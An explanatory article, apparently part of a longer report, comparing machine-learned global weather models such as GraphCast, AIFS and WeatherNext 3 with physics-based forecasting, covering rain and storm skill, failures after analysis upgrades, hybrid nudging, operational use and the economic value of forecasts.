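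A model can forecast an atmospheric river well and still forecast its rain poorly. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and AIFS with two US physics-based systems, the GFS and the average of the GEFS ensemble. It used the fractions skill score, which compares the share of nearby points with heavy rain in the forecast with the share in the observations. A perfect score is 1. For heavy rain one day ahead, the learned models scored about 0.61 and the physics-based systems 0.22 to 0.24.

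The learned models were less accurate at predicting rainfall amounts. In places with heavy rain, they predicted too much at first and too little by day ten. At day one, the GFS and GEFS matched the observed mix of light and heavy rain more closely, but they became much too dry at longer lead times.

The gap in placement is probably exaggerated. The correlation between GFS rain and IMERG was below about 0.13 even one day ahead. That is surprisingly low for rain from large weather systems, and may partly reflect how the data were processed. The comparison also left out ECMWF's physics-based model, which is usually a stronger baseline than GFS.

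### A windstorm on a 2.5 km grid

Storms outside the tropics have narrow bands of strong wind that global models also miss. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023) found that every learned model they tested underestimated the peak winds of Storm Ciarán, which killed sixteen people in Europe.

A finer grid doesn't automatically fix this. Bris, a learned model from the Norwegian weather service, has a 2.5 km grid over Scandinavia and its surroundings and a 31 km grid elsewhere. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) compared Bris with MEPS, a physics-based system with the same regional resolution, on Poly, a severe storm that hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023.

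Six hours ahead, Bris placed the storm's centre about 17 km from its position in the analysis, compared with 14 km for MEPS. The strongest surface wind was 23.5 m/s in Bris, 26.1 in MEPS and 26.4 in the analysis, but Bris still had a lower RMSE for wind than MEPS. Thirty hours ahead, Bris underestimated the strong winds south of the centre, about 1.5 km above the ground, by at least 10 m/s.

Bris also broke physical balances that MEPS kept, because its maps contain small, random-looking ripples. In geostrophic balance, the wind speed depends on how steeply a pressure surface slopes:

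v = (1/f) × ΔΦ/Δx

ΔΦ is the difference in geopotential between two points, Δx is the distance between them, and f, about 0.00012 per second at this latitude, represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. An error of 2 m²/s² shifts the pressure surface by 20 cm. It changes the implied wind by 0.6 m/s between points 28 km apart, and by 6.7 m/s between points 2.5 km apart.

Pasquini and colleagues found that Bris's winds were much further from geostrophic balance than those of MEPS or the analysis, and that the gap grew with lead time. Averaging every value over a square of 13 by 13 grid points, 32.5 km on a side, removed most of the excess imbalance. Bris also failed to conserve mass at small scales. Where air spreads out horizontally, vertical motion has to replace it. These two patterns matched in MEPS, but in Bris they matched only over large areas.

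The cause isn't certain. Bris trained on 43 years of ERA5 but only 3.3 years of 2.5 km analyses, so it had few examples of fine detail, and Pasquini and colleagues suspect that the network's design may also contribute. They studied one storm and a version of Bris trained on squared error. A newer ensemble version uses a CRPS-based loss that also scores patterns of different sizes. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) reports that this version, like MEPS, gave high chances of strong gales along the southern Norwegian coast 48 hours before Storm Dave. The forecasts were still weaker than the strongest winds, which reached 37.9 m/s at one mountain station, probably in part because the peak came between two six-hourly forecast times.

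### Finer grids and generated detail

Regional learned models have done better on atmospheric rivers. Messori and colleagues report that a 6 km model for western North America captured extreme rain from these rivers better than the IFS and its own 31 km parent model, and was competitive with West-WRF, a physics-based regional model. *West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026) checks its successor's forecasts of integrated vapour transport (IVT), made on a 2 km grid, against measurements from instruments dropped from aircraft into atmospheric rivers. The successor's RMSE was 3.2% lower than West-WRF's one day ahead, and the gap was wider at four and five days. This comparison favours the learned model, because West-WRF ran on a coarser 9 km grid.

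Another approach, called downscaling, adds fine detail to a coarse forecast. Many detailed maps are consistent with the same coarse one, so a network trained on squared error would produce a blurred average of them. Generative methods instead produce individual maps, usually with diffusion. Nvidia's CorrDiff first predicts the average detailed map with an ordinary network, then uses diffusion to add the detail that the average lacks. Nvidia's StormCast also predicts how storms evolve, advancing a map of the central United States with 3 km resolution an hour at a time and using coarser weather maps for the surrounding conditions.

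Downscaling can substantially improve rain forecasts from both learned and physics-based models. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a diffusion model that produces rain from another model's forecast. With GraphCast's forecasts as input, its 50-member ensemble beat both ENS and GenCast at every reported lead time, measured against IMERG. It did about as well with forecasts from HRES, a physics-based model, and less well with Pangu-Weather's. Much of the advantage therefore probably comes from the diffusion model.

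The heaviest rain remains difficult to forecast at any resolution. Messori and colleagues cite a method that refines FuXi's rain forecasts to a 1 km grid. It beats HRES over China, but both underestimated the most intense rain.

### Learning rain from satellites

To address the flawed training target, Rasp and colleagues trained Google's WeatherNext 3 on two satellite-based rainfall estimates as well as the usual analysis rainfall. One estimate is IMERG, and the other, PARDIG, comes from a separate neural network trained on satellite radar measurements. In Google's internal analysis, PARDIG agreed better than IMERG with ground radar and rain gauges.

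In *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), Google promises rain forecasts up to 50% more accurate for people planning a day or more ahead. According to its developer guide, this figure is the reduction in Brier score and CRPS compared with physics-based models, measured against the satellite-based IMERG dataset. IMERG was also one of the model's training targets, and the gain against rain gauges was at most about 10%.

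The figure is also weak evidence about dangerous rain. Rasp and colleagues found the largest improvements near the boundary between rain and no rain. They stopped scoring at 4 mm in six hours because heavier falls were too rare for reliable results, and left extreme rain to future work. Hourly updates offer a clearer benefit for fast-developing storms. WeatherNext 3 uses new satellite images to update its forecast every hour, which gives it two to three more hours of lead time for rain than a version that updates every six hours.

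### Physics-based rain is changing too

Any comparison with HRES predates the IFS upgrade of May 2026, which lets the wind carry showers inland. The thunderstorm scheme now normally passes 40% of its rain and snow to the cloud scheme (ECMWF, 2026). Chevallier, Clare and Lang (*IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, 2026) report that, with the upgrade, single forecasts for northern central Europe in the summer and autumn of 2025 had smaller errors against radar and matched the observed pattern better.

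The new version's ensemble gives better forecasts of more than 10 mm of rain in 24 hours, the rain that matters most for floods. It also predicts light rain too often, which made the overall CRPS slightly worse. This average score alone therefore does not show the improvement for heavier rain.

Post-processing corrects some of the remaining errors. When ECMWF recalibrated its ecPoint rainfall system for the upgrade, it added the dryness of the air near the ground as a factor. Tests had shown that the model greatly overpredicts rain when that air is dry and underpredicts it when the air is almost saturated.

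Physics-based regional models can also use a learned forecast as input. In a study of the July 2023 floods in North China, which Messori and colleagues review, researchers ran the regional model WRF with Pangu-Weather supplying the weather conditions at the region's edges. WRF's forecasts of rain above 400 mm were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the GFS supplied those conditions.

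## Do learned models still need physics-based ones?

Learned models still depend on physics-based ones. Nearly all learn from reanalyses or analyses, which physics-based models help to produce, and nearly all start each forecast from an analysis. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that AIFS still has a "hard dependency" on ECMWF's data assimilation. When ECMWF improved that assimilation in May 2026, its physics-based forecasts got better, but those of several learned models got worse. ECMWF now also runs a learned model that works from observations alone, but in published tests it becomes less accurate than the physics-based model in the upper air after about a day.

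### What the analysis leaves out

According to Boucher and colleagues, ERA5's data assimilation uses less than 5% of the available observations. This is partly because the system needs formulas to infer temperature and humidity from satellite measurements, and it makes little use of measurements those formulas handle badly. Boucher and colleagues also note that learned models with very different designs have reached about the same skill, which suggests that their shared training data now limits them more than their network design does.

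Errors in the starting state may matter more than errors in the forecast model. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by George Craig that a better model could add one or two days of useful lead time, while better starting states could add four or five. A network that learns from analyses and also starts from them is mostly limited to the smaller gain. The split is uncertain, though, because the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart, as Vonich and Hakim's experiments with GraphCast showed.

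Analyses are also out of date by the time forecasters can use them. ECMWF produces one every six hours and needs several hours to collect the observations and run the assimilation. Rasp and colleagues calculate that the newest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

Developers also need a steady supply of new analyses. In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the model on data up to 2022 and another on data up to 2020. The version with less data was only about as good as the previous AIFS at forecasting 500-hectopascal height and 850-hectopascal temperature. Most of the new model's upper-air improvement therefore came from the extra data, although the training schedules also differed slightly.

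### An upgrade that made learned forecasts worse

ERA5 comes from the 2016 version of the IFS, but daily forecasts start from the analysis of the current version. Developers adjust models for this difference by fine-tuning them, a shorter final training stage on recent operational analyses. For AIFS v1.1, ECMWF updated the parameters 260,000 times on ERA5 and then about 7,900 times, or about 3% of all updates, on operational analyses from 2016 to 2022.

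The May 2026 upgrade to the IFS, Cycle 50r1, changed the analysis more than most upgrades do. The IFS now assimilates observations of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together, uses a new ocean and sea-ice model, and treats snow on the ice better.

Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, tested the effect before the launch. They ran each learned model both from the old analysis and from a pre-operational version of the new one, for 21 January to 20 March 2026. They scored upper-air forecasts against the analysis from the same version of the IFS, and surface forecasts against weather stations.

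| Model | Fine-tuned on operational analyses? | Errors after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | n/a | Smaller |
| Pangu-Weather | No | About the same |
| FourCastNet | No | About the same |
| AIFS v1.1 | Yes | Larger |
| Aurora | Yes | Larger |
| GraphCast | Yes | Larger, by the widest margin |

GraphCast's six-day forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its errors grew there. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suspect that the new treatment of sea ice was the cause. The average bias over the northern hemisphere barely changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

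A made-up example shows how fine-tuning can cause this. Suppose that, in the same weather, the air over a patch of sea ice is −20 °C in ERA5, −21 °C in the old operational analysis and −19 °C in the new one. A network trained only on ERA5 gets a starting temperature that is 1 °C off both before and after the upgrade. A network fine-tuned to the old analysis has no mismatch before the upgrade, but a 2 °C mismatch after it. It then forecasts as if the air had warmed by 2 °C, when only the software has changed.

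The results in the table fit this explanation, but the models also differ in many other ways. AIFS provides stronger evidence because ECMWF could change its fine-tuning and see whether the problem shrank.

### Adapting AIFS and retiring GraphCast

Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that two-metre temperature errors rose by up to 20% when AIFS v1 started from the new analysis. ECMWF had only about five months of data from early versions of Cycle 50r1 to adapt the model, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024.

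Chantry and colleagues tried two ways of training on the new data. The first added a final training stage on that data alone. Depending on the size of the parameter updates, the network either matched those few months too closely (overfitting) or failed to learn the new analysis properly. The second mixed the new data with the operational analyses already used for fine-tuning. This worked better, and ECMWF adopted it for AIFS v2. When both versions start from the new analysis, v2 is clearly more accurate than v1.1.

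The adaptation is weakest in the Arctic, where two-metre temperature errors rose by up to 30% when each version was scored against its own analysis. Clare and colleagues still call the remaining effect small, which is compatible with the 30% figure because that figure comes from the worst-affected places and was calculated by taking the new analysis as the truth. When scored against observations, the ensemble version of AIFS still generally forecasts Arctic temperatures better than the new IFS. December was the only northern winter month in the new training data, and ECMWF expects AIFS v3 to improve as more data accumulate.

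Adapting GraphCast, Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet in the same way would have required further training of other organisations' models. ECMWF had run them daily as experiments, some since 2023, and stopped on 12 May 2026, when the new cycle went live. The poorer scores prompted the decision, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also give other reasons: Aurora and Pangu-Weather don't forecast rain, Google and Nvidia have replaced GraphCast and FourCastNet with ensemble models, and the German, Canadian and US weather services now run their own learned models. Anyone can still run the retired models using ECMWF's open data.

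Other developers who fine-tune on ECMWF's analyses face the same problem with each major upgrade. Google trained the operational version of WeatherNext 3 on data through 30 June 2026, including experimental Cycle 50r1 data from January on. Skipping fine-tuning would avoid the problem, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues consider fine-tuning essential for the best possible forecasts.

### Rain pox

A year earlier, AIFS had failed in a stranger way, forecasting rain at isolated grid points far from any weather system. This began soon after February 2025, when the first version to include soil moisture and soil temperature became operational. ECMWF staff called the problem "rain pox" because the rain appeared as spots on the maps.

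ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes spots of false rain that always seemed to appear in the same places, such as one in the Fens of eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. Rain could accumulate there day after day under high pressure and a cloudless sky, usually at 1 or 2 mm a day but occasionally at up to 25 mm. The problem affected only some forecasts and could occur at the start, middle or end of the 15 days. During real rain, the false rain seemed to be added on top, which made it much harder to detect.

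The cause was a false relationship between soil moisture and rain. Rain wets the soil, so the two go together in the training data, and a network can use either to predict the other. If the soil at some place reaches a certain wetness in ERA5 only during heavy rain, a network could learn to forecast rain whenever the soil is that wet. It would then forecast rain even in dry weather if a new version of the IFS started the soil at that wetness.

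According to Pinnington, such a change triggered the failure when a new IFS cycle altered the soil moisture in the starting states. ECMWF (2025) separately reported a fault in the soil moisture of its physics-based forecasts, which it fixed on 14 May 2025. That notice doesn't mention AIFS, but it probably concerns the same fault, since Pinnington lists correcting the IFS's starting states as the first half of the repair.

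The second half was to retrain AIFS with the weight of soil moisture in the training loss cut by a factor of 100. The original weight had strongly rewarded accurate predictions of soil moisture, which strengthened the false link. The lower weight favours the dominant physical relationship, in which rain determines soil moisture. The retrained model, v1.1, had about the same overall skill and no spots. ECMWF's list of known issues dates its release to July 2025, while Moldovan and colleagues give 27 August.

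Average scores were a poor guide to this fault, because it affected few places and fixing it hardly changed the scores. Tests on past years could also have missed it, because the false link visibly harmed forecasts only when soil moisture departed from the pattern in the training data. Wrong soil moisture also damages a physics-based model's forecast, but it can't make the model produce rain from a cloudless sky.

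### Replacing data assimilation

One way to reduce the dependence on physics is to train a network to do the assimilation. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* presents Aardvark, a single learned system that replaces the assimilation, the forecast model and the post-processing. It takes in raw observations and produces both global maps and forecasts for individual places. Its developers reported that its global forecasts beat an operational physics-based system for several variables and lead times. Aardvark doesn't need an analysis to start a forecast, but it learned to produce its maps from ERA5, which was made with a physics-based model.

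*FuXiWeather2* (2026) tests a learned analysis more directly. The fairest check uses measurements that none of the competing systems has assimilated, here from satellites that track how the atmosphere bends radio signals from navigation satellites. Below about 9 km (the 300-hectopascal level), the learned analysis had smaller errors than ERA5 and the analyses of ECMWF and the US weather service. Higher up, it was worse than ECMWF's analysis, possibly because it used fewer observations there.

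### Forecasting observations from observations

ECMWF is also trying to remove both dependencies at once. Its direct observation prediction project, AI-DOP, trains networks on measurements alone, without analysis or reanalysis. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced the project's main model, which has the same name.

In training, the network receives the satellite and ground observations from a 12-hour window, and the answer is the observations of the next 12 hours. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, describe the steps:

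- The encoder attaches each observation to the nearest point of a grid with a spacing of about one degree, where 1,024 numbers describe the state of the atmosphere and surface.
- A transformer advances these numbers through the next 12 hours in four steps of three hours.
- For each measurement to be predicted, the decoder combines the numbers at the three nearest grid points.

The network predicts radiation directly, so nobody has to supply a formula that links radiation to temperature. To do this well, it has to learn how different measurements relate to one another. It can therefore use satellite data and wind measurements from elsewhere to forecast the wind at 200 hectopascals over regions where no instrument measures it.

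Boucher and colleagues compared GraphDOP's forecasts for June 2022 with those of the IFS at the same resolution, scoring both against instrument measurements. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate in the upper air for the first 24 to 36 hours. After that, GraphDOP's errors grew faster, especially for 500-hectopascal height and 200-hectopascal winds.

GraphDOP did much better near the ground. Its two-metre temperature error began at 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the IFS, and stayed lower until day four. Its ten-metre wind forecasts were better than those of the IFS for all ten days.

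GraphDOP's surface results probably overstate its advantage as a forecaster. It trains directly on station measurements, so it can learn local corrections that the IFS would get only from post-processing. It is also trained to minimize squared error, which favors smooth forecasts. The test covers one summer month, and errors were larger in winter, partly because the training data lacked snow observations.

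Speed is a clearer benefit. In April 2026, Boucher and colleagues reported that a prototype delivered its forecast ten minutes after the last observations came in. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts*, published in November 2026, describes the system as running in real time and capturing significant weather events without an analysis.

A network that works from satellite observations has to cope with changing inputs when it runs every day, because satellites fail and new ones carry instruments it never trained on. A physics-based assimilation system can use the laws of radiation to calculate what a new instrument should measure, whereas a network has to learn this from examples. ECMWF's developers list changes in the observing system as an unsolved problem. Their project also uses quality-control tools borrowed from 4D-Var, the older physics-based assimilation system.

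A sister model, AIFS-DOP, could eventually reduce the need for reanalysis too. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that AIFS-DOP, trained on observations instead of ERA5, reconstructs a complete state of the atmosphere.

### Adding observations to an analysis

Google's WeatherNext 3 is a compromise. It still starts from two analyses six hours apart, but it also receives the 12 latest hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. Each image arrives about an hour after the satellite takes it, so the latest one is at least five hours newer than the latest analysis.

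WeatherNext 3 can issue a new forecast every hour only because a physics-based model fills the gaps between analyses. At 2 p.m. UTC, for example, the newest satellite image is from 1 p.m., while the newest analysis is from 6 a.m. WeatherNext 3 needs atmospheric data for 8 a.m. to go with the images, so it uses ECMWF's two-hour physics-based forecast.

Analyses also fill gaps between weather stations. Google trained part of the network on station measurements of temperature and humidity, and at first the network's forecasts had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas, where there are few instruments. Rasp and colleagues reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations at random locations to each hour of training data, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data.

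The station training helps explain WeatherNext 3's large lead over the physics-based ENS in temperature at unseen stations, and its lead in relative humidity was similar. Its upper-air forecasts were about 5% better than WeatherNext 2's, a gain of about six hours of lead time. The largest gains were for humidity in the middle and upper atmosphere, which satellites observe well. Rasp and colleagues took this as a hint that the satellite images helped, but WeatherNext 3 is also larger and was trained on more years of data.

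### Building physics into a learned model

The simplest way to add physics to a network is to limit its output. Before 2025, AIFS sometimes forecast negative rain, or more rain from thunderstorms than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step that turns negative values into zero and calculates thunderstorm rain as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the total.

This improved rain forecasts by up to 12%, equal to about a day of lead time, mostly by removing false drizzle. Retraining the model without the limit on total rain removed most of the gain. Without the limit, a forecast of −0.2 mm on a dry day is as wrong as one of +0.2 mm, so the network must output exactly zero to be correct. With the limit, negative values are set to zero, which correctly forecasts no rain. But the limit doesn't make the model conserve water or energy.

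Google's NeuralGCM keeps much more of the physics. Its solver for the large-scale flow is conventional, and neural networks trained on ERA5 replace the parametrizations, as *Track-Dependent Links between Tropical Cyclones and Extratropical Predictability* (2026) describes. For a state X,

dX/dt = Φ(X) + Ψ(X)

Φ stands for the equations of motion, solved on a coarse grid. Ψ is the learned part, which supplies the effects of clouds, sunlight, turbulence and everything else the grid can't represent. During training, the program traces forecast errors back through the solver and adjusts Ψ until the two parts work well together. A network trained separately to imitate a thunderstorm scheme would lack this feedback.

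In a 2024 paper, NeuralGCM was competitive with the best learned models up to ten days ahead and with ECMWF's ensemble up to 15 days. It could also simulate decades of climate when given sea temperatures, though it did not extrapolate to much warmer climates. Its ensemble version has a coarse grid of 1.4 degrees, about 155 km. It was trained on ERA5, so it depends on reanalysis as other learned models do.

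Networks can also replace a single parametrization to save computing time. Messori and colleagues cite a network in South Korea's operational model that calculates the effects of radiation up to 2,000 times faster than the original scheme, without making rain or temperature forecasts significantly worse.

### Steering a physics-based model

Learned models are best at large-scale weather patterns, while physics-based models represent fine detail and extremes more faithfully. Spectral nudging combines the two by splitting the weather map into waves of different lengths and pulling only the longest waves of the physics-based forecast towards those of a learned one.

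Canada's weather service nudged its global physics-based model, GEM, toward GraphCast's forecasts of temperature and wind between 850 and 250 hectopascals, for waves longer than about 2,250 km. The nudged model gained up to 34 hours of predictive skill, kept realistic small-scale detail, and improved its forecasts of rain and tropical cyclone tracks. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these results and tests the method with the IFS and a special version of AIFS.

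They added one term to the equations for temperature and for the rotation of the wind:

∂X/∂t = … − (f g / τ)(X_IFS − X_AIFS)

The time scale τ is 12 hours. If the IFS is 2 °C warmer than AIFS over a wide region, the nudging term removes about 0.02 °C in each 7.5-minute step. Acting alone, it would reduce the difference to 0.27 °C after a day. The factor f gradually strengthens the nudging over the first 12 hours, because the unmodified IFS is more accurate just after the start. The factor g switches it off in the stratosphere, where AIFS does less well. The nudging affects only waves longer than 2,000 km, so smaller features follow the IFS's own equations.

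Polichtchouk and colleagues ran more than 640 ten-day forecasts that started between June 2024 and February 2026. The hybrid gained up to 1.5 days of skill over the unmodified IFS in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere, and it made fewer very bad forecasts. It predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than the IFS did, and intensity about as accurately. In a forecast of October 2025's Storm Amy almost five days ahead, AIFS underestimated the strongest winds over western Scotland. The hybrid kept those winds and came closest to the analysis overall.

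A hybrid forecast takes about 13% more computing than a full IFS run, mostly because the nudging is applied only below the stratosphere. It also needs an analysis to start, and it inherits some weaknesses of the learned model. The special AIFS was trained on rollouts of only 36 hours because training on 72 hours weakened even the largest waves. Nudging the inflow and outflow of air caused errors in tropical pressure because it distorted the twice-daily pressure wave that the sun drives around the globe.

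The same approach works for ensembles. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) reports substantially better large-scale forecasts when AIFS ENS steers the members of the physics-based ensemble. Surface weather forecasts also improve, although the nudging doesn't act on the land surface directly. The hybrid forecasts could later be used to train networks that add fine detail, which might reduce the number of full physics-based runs ECMWF needs every day.

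Combining finished forecasts is simpler. In ECMWF's 2025 competition for forecasts several weeks ahead, the best system for every variable and lead time was a statistical correction applied to both the physics-based model and AIFS. It beat six weather services and AIFS itself, according to Messori and colleagues.

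## How do weather services use learned forecasts, and what can go wrong?

ECMWF and the national weather services of the United States, Germany and Canada run learned models every day and have kept their physics-based models. In most cases the learned forecast is an extra one for forecasters to consult, though the US service also combines both kinds in a single ensemble. How much the learned forecast helps depends on the decisions people make with it, and some of its faults are hard to see on a map.

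### Who runs what

| Service | Learned model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single, AIFS ENS | Supplement the physics-based IFS |
| US National Weather Service | AIGFS, AIGEFS | Supplement the physics-based GFS and its ensemble, GEFS |
| US National Weather Service | HGEFS | Blends GEFS and AIGEFS |
| Germany's weather service | AICON | Supplements the physics-based ICON |
| Canada's weather service | GEML | Supplements the physics-based GEM |
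| US National Hurricane Center | Google's cyclone model | One of several models that human forecasters weigh |

When ECMWF launched AIFS in February 2025, its director of forecasts, Florian Pappenberger, described the learned and physics-based systems as complementary. This is partly because learned models still produce far fewer variables than traditional ones, and at coarser resolution in space and time, as Dueben and colleagues note.

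ECMWF stopped running GraphCast in May 2026, but the US weather agency NOAA still uses a version of it called AIGFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe how NOAA built AIGFS by fine-tuning GraphCast on NOAA's own analyses and ECMWF's data. AIGFS went into operation in December 2025 and runs four times a day, forecasting 16 days ahead. It generally beats the GFS, especially on tropical cyclone tracks five to six days ahead.

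An AIGFS run uses about 0.3% of the computing of a GFS run, but its grid spacing is about 28 km, compared with 13 km for GFS. The learned ensemble, AIGEFS, allows a fairer comparison because it has the same grid spacing as its physics-based counterpart, and it needs about 9% of the computing. Neither figure includes training, as Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News when the agency launched the models.

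The 31 members of AIGEFS start from the same disturbed states as the members of GEFS and use different sets of parameters saved during training. AIGEFS performs about as well as GEFS. The hybrid, HGEFS, pools the two into 62 members, and Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms both ensembles on all the major atmospheric variables.

Pooling helps because the two models make partly different mistakes. Suppose each has a typical temperature error of 2 °C and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the two forecasts then has a typical error of 2 × √((1 + 0.5)/2), or about 1.7 °C. Some of the hybrid's gain may come from its size, since an ordinary CRPS favours larger ensembles. However, HGEFS predicts hurricane strength less well than GEFS, presumably because half its members come from a model that makes storms too weak.

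NOAA upgraded AIGFS in July 2026. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), the new version trains on a loss that compares patterns across the sphere instead of errors at single grid points, much as Subich and colleagues did to stop GraphCast from blurring. The upgraded model blurs less at long range and gives better forecasts of rain and cyclone strength. NOAA's own accounts of the first version disagree. Wang and colleagues found its forecasts of cyclone strength somewhat worse than those of the GFS, while NOAA's *Change Log* rates them as comparable and lists a similar loss for that version.

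A spokesperson told CBS News that the new models aren't meant to replace the traditional ones, and NOAA's other work supports this. The National Weather Service's *Termination of Various Products from the Global Forecast System* (2026) mentions that version 17 of the GFS is in development. In November 2026 the agency launched a new physics-based system for North America, which updates hourly and should improve forecasts of severe storms (CIRES, *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut*, 2026).

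Ben Bouallègue and colleagues recommend several real-time forecasts, including Germany's AICON and Canada's GEML, to users who miss the models from outside ECMWF that it has retired. Canada has also tested using GraphCast to steer the large-scale weather in its physics-based model, GEM.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center compare Google's model with the others, then use their judgement to combine the forecasts into a single track. For Hurricane Isaias, they moved the track part of the way towards Google's.

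### When a forecast is worth acting on

Suppose it costs a fruit grower €1,000 a night to protect an orchard from frost, and a frost on an unprotected night destroys €10,000 of blossom. If the chance of frost is p, leaving the orchard unprotected costs p × €10,000 on average. Protection is the better choice when that exceeds €1,000, so the grower should act whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. The general rule is to act when

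p > C / L

where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it would avoid. On a night with a 30% chance of frost, this grower should protect the orchard. A neighbour whose protection costs €5,000 has a ratio of 0.5 and should not.

To judge a forecasting system over many nights, add up what its user spends. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which tests rain forecasts for the next six hours, uses this average expense:

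E = [(hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L] / number of forecasts

The economic value V compares E with two other expenses. One is that of the best fixed habit, which means protecting always or never, whichever is cheaper. The other is that of a perfect forecast:

V = (E_habit − E) / (E_habit − E_perfect)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast that does no better than habit has a value of 0.

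The table shows what each grower would spend over 100 hypothetical nights, 10 of them with frost, using each of two yes-or-no forecasts. The eager forecast predicts 8 of the frosts and raises 10 false alarms. The reserved forecast predicts 6 and raises 2.

| | Protection costs €1,000 | Protection costs €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed habit | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Eager forecast | €38,000 (value 0.69) | €110,000 (value −0.2) |
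| Reserved forecast | €48,000 (value 0.58) | €80,000 (value 0.4) |
| Perfect forecast | €10,000 | €50,000 |

The first grower should use the eager forecast, because a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The second should use the reserved one, and would do better to ignore the eager forecast than to use it. The two forecasts are worth the same when a false alarm costs a fifth as much as a miss.

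A 2026 study found this pattern in ECMWF's two single forecasts, HRES and AIFS. In some Southern European cities, HRES was worth more when protection was cheap compared with the loss, and AIFS was worth more when protection was expensive (*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*). HRES caught more of the extreme events, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms. Smoothing is a likely cause, since a model that flattens peaks will forecast values above a warning threshold less often. Messori and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the better choice depends on the place, the variable and the cost.

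The simple rule treats every night separately. *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties for two problems in real warning systems. Losses can compound when a forecast misses several days in a row, and people stop listening after repeated false alarms. If the first grower ignored a quarter of the eager forecast's warnings, that forecast would catch only 6 frosts and the bill would rise from €38,000 to €53,500. The reserved forecast would then be cheaper, provided the grower still trusted it. Compounding losses would instead favour the forecast that misses less.

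Ensembles largely avoid this choice because each user can apply a different threshold to the same probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single learned forecast with a learned ensemble on events in the top or bottom tenth of the local range. One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for those with ratios from 0.01 to 0.89.

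Users with even lower ratios are hard to serve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that its own learned ensemble, Google's FGN and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble all struggle to provide value for rain and wind when the ratio is below 0.01. One likely reason is that a 50-member ensemble can't show a chance between zero and 2%, so someone who should act at 0.5% gets no usable signal.

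Many disasters fall in this low range. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) applies the rule to power companies that use learned forecasts to decide when to send repair crews ahead of a storm. The forecasts were most valuable at a ratio of 0.022, close to how often the outages occur, because always acting and never acting then cost about the same and a company without a forecast has the least basis for choosing. The forecasts delivered 38% of a perfect forecast's benefit one day ahead and 30% five days ahead, so waiting for a better forecast gains fairly little. Sending crews early pays if it costs less than $1,546 per county per day under the study's central assumptions, or $15,457 under more generous ones. That tenfold range partly reflects uncertainty about how much faster early crews restore power, which can't be measured from the data.

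A more accurate forecast helps a user only if it changes the user's decision. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) compares the costs of users who rely on the IFS with the costs of users who rely on Arches, a learned model. For protection against heat above 36 °C, both groups had the same costs at many places in central Europe, because it never got hot enough there for either model's forecasts to trigger protection.

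### Faults that look like weather

A physics-based simulation that goes badly wrong often becomes unstable and stops, or produces impossible values, while a learned model generally produces realistic-looking maps even when its forecast is wrong. AIFS's spots of false rain in 2025 were odd enough for forecasters to notice, but GraphCast's cold bias over Russia, which appeared when ECMWF changed its analysis, would have looked like an ordinary cold spell on any single map.

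ECMWF publishes lists of known faults for the IFS and for both versions of AIFS. The first entry for AIFS Single is that its forecasts are too smooth, with too little variation in patterns smaller than about 1,000 km. Entries that no longer apply stay on the page in grey for people who study old forecasts. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* describes artefacts that appear under high ground, mostly beyond ten days. For example, a 15-day forecast can show a false temperature pattern beneath the Andes at the 1,000-hectopascal level, which lies inside the mountains. The temperature there has no practical use, but similar artefacts appear in sea-level pressure, which is on nearly every weather map.

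Retraining can fix some faults. The May 2026 version of AIFS ENS no longer blurs the current map before adding the predicted change. It was trained with a loss that scores patterns at several scales, and it can't output negative rain. ECMWF reports fewer artefacts and less spurious light rain as a result.

A list of known faults helps only if forecasters read it. In November 2025 ECMWF ran three online sessions for working forecasters, which drew people from more than 100 countries. Its *An AIFS guide for operational forecasters* (2025) covers the models' known faults as well as their scores.

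### Watching for changes upstream

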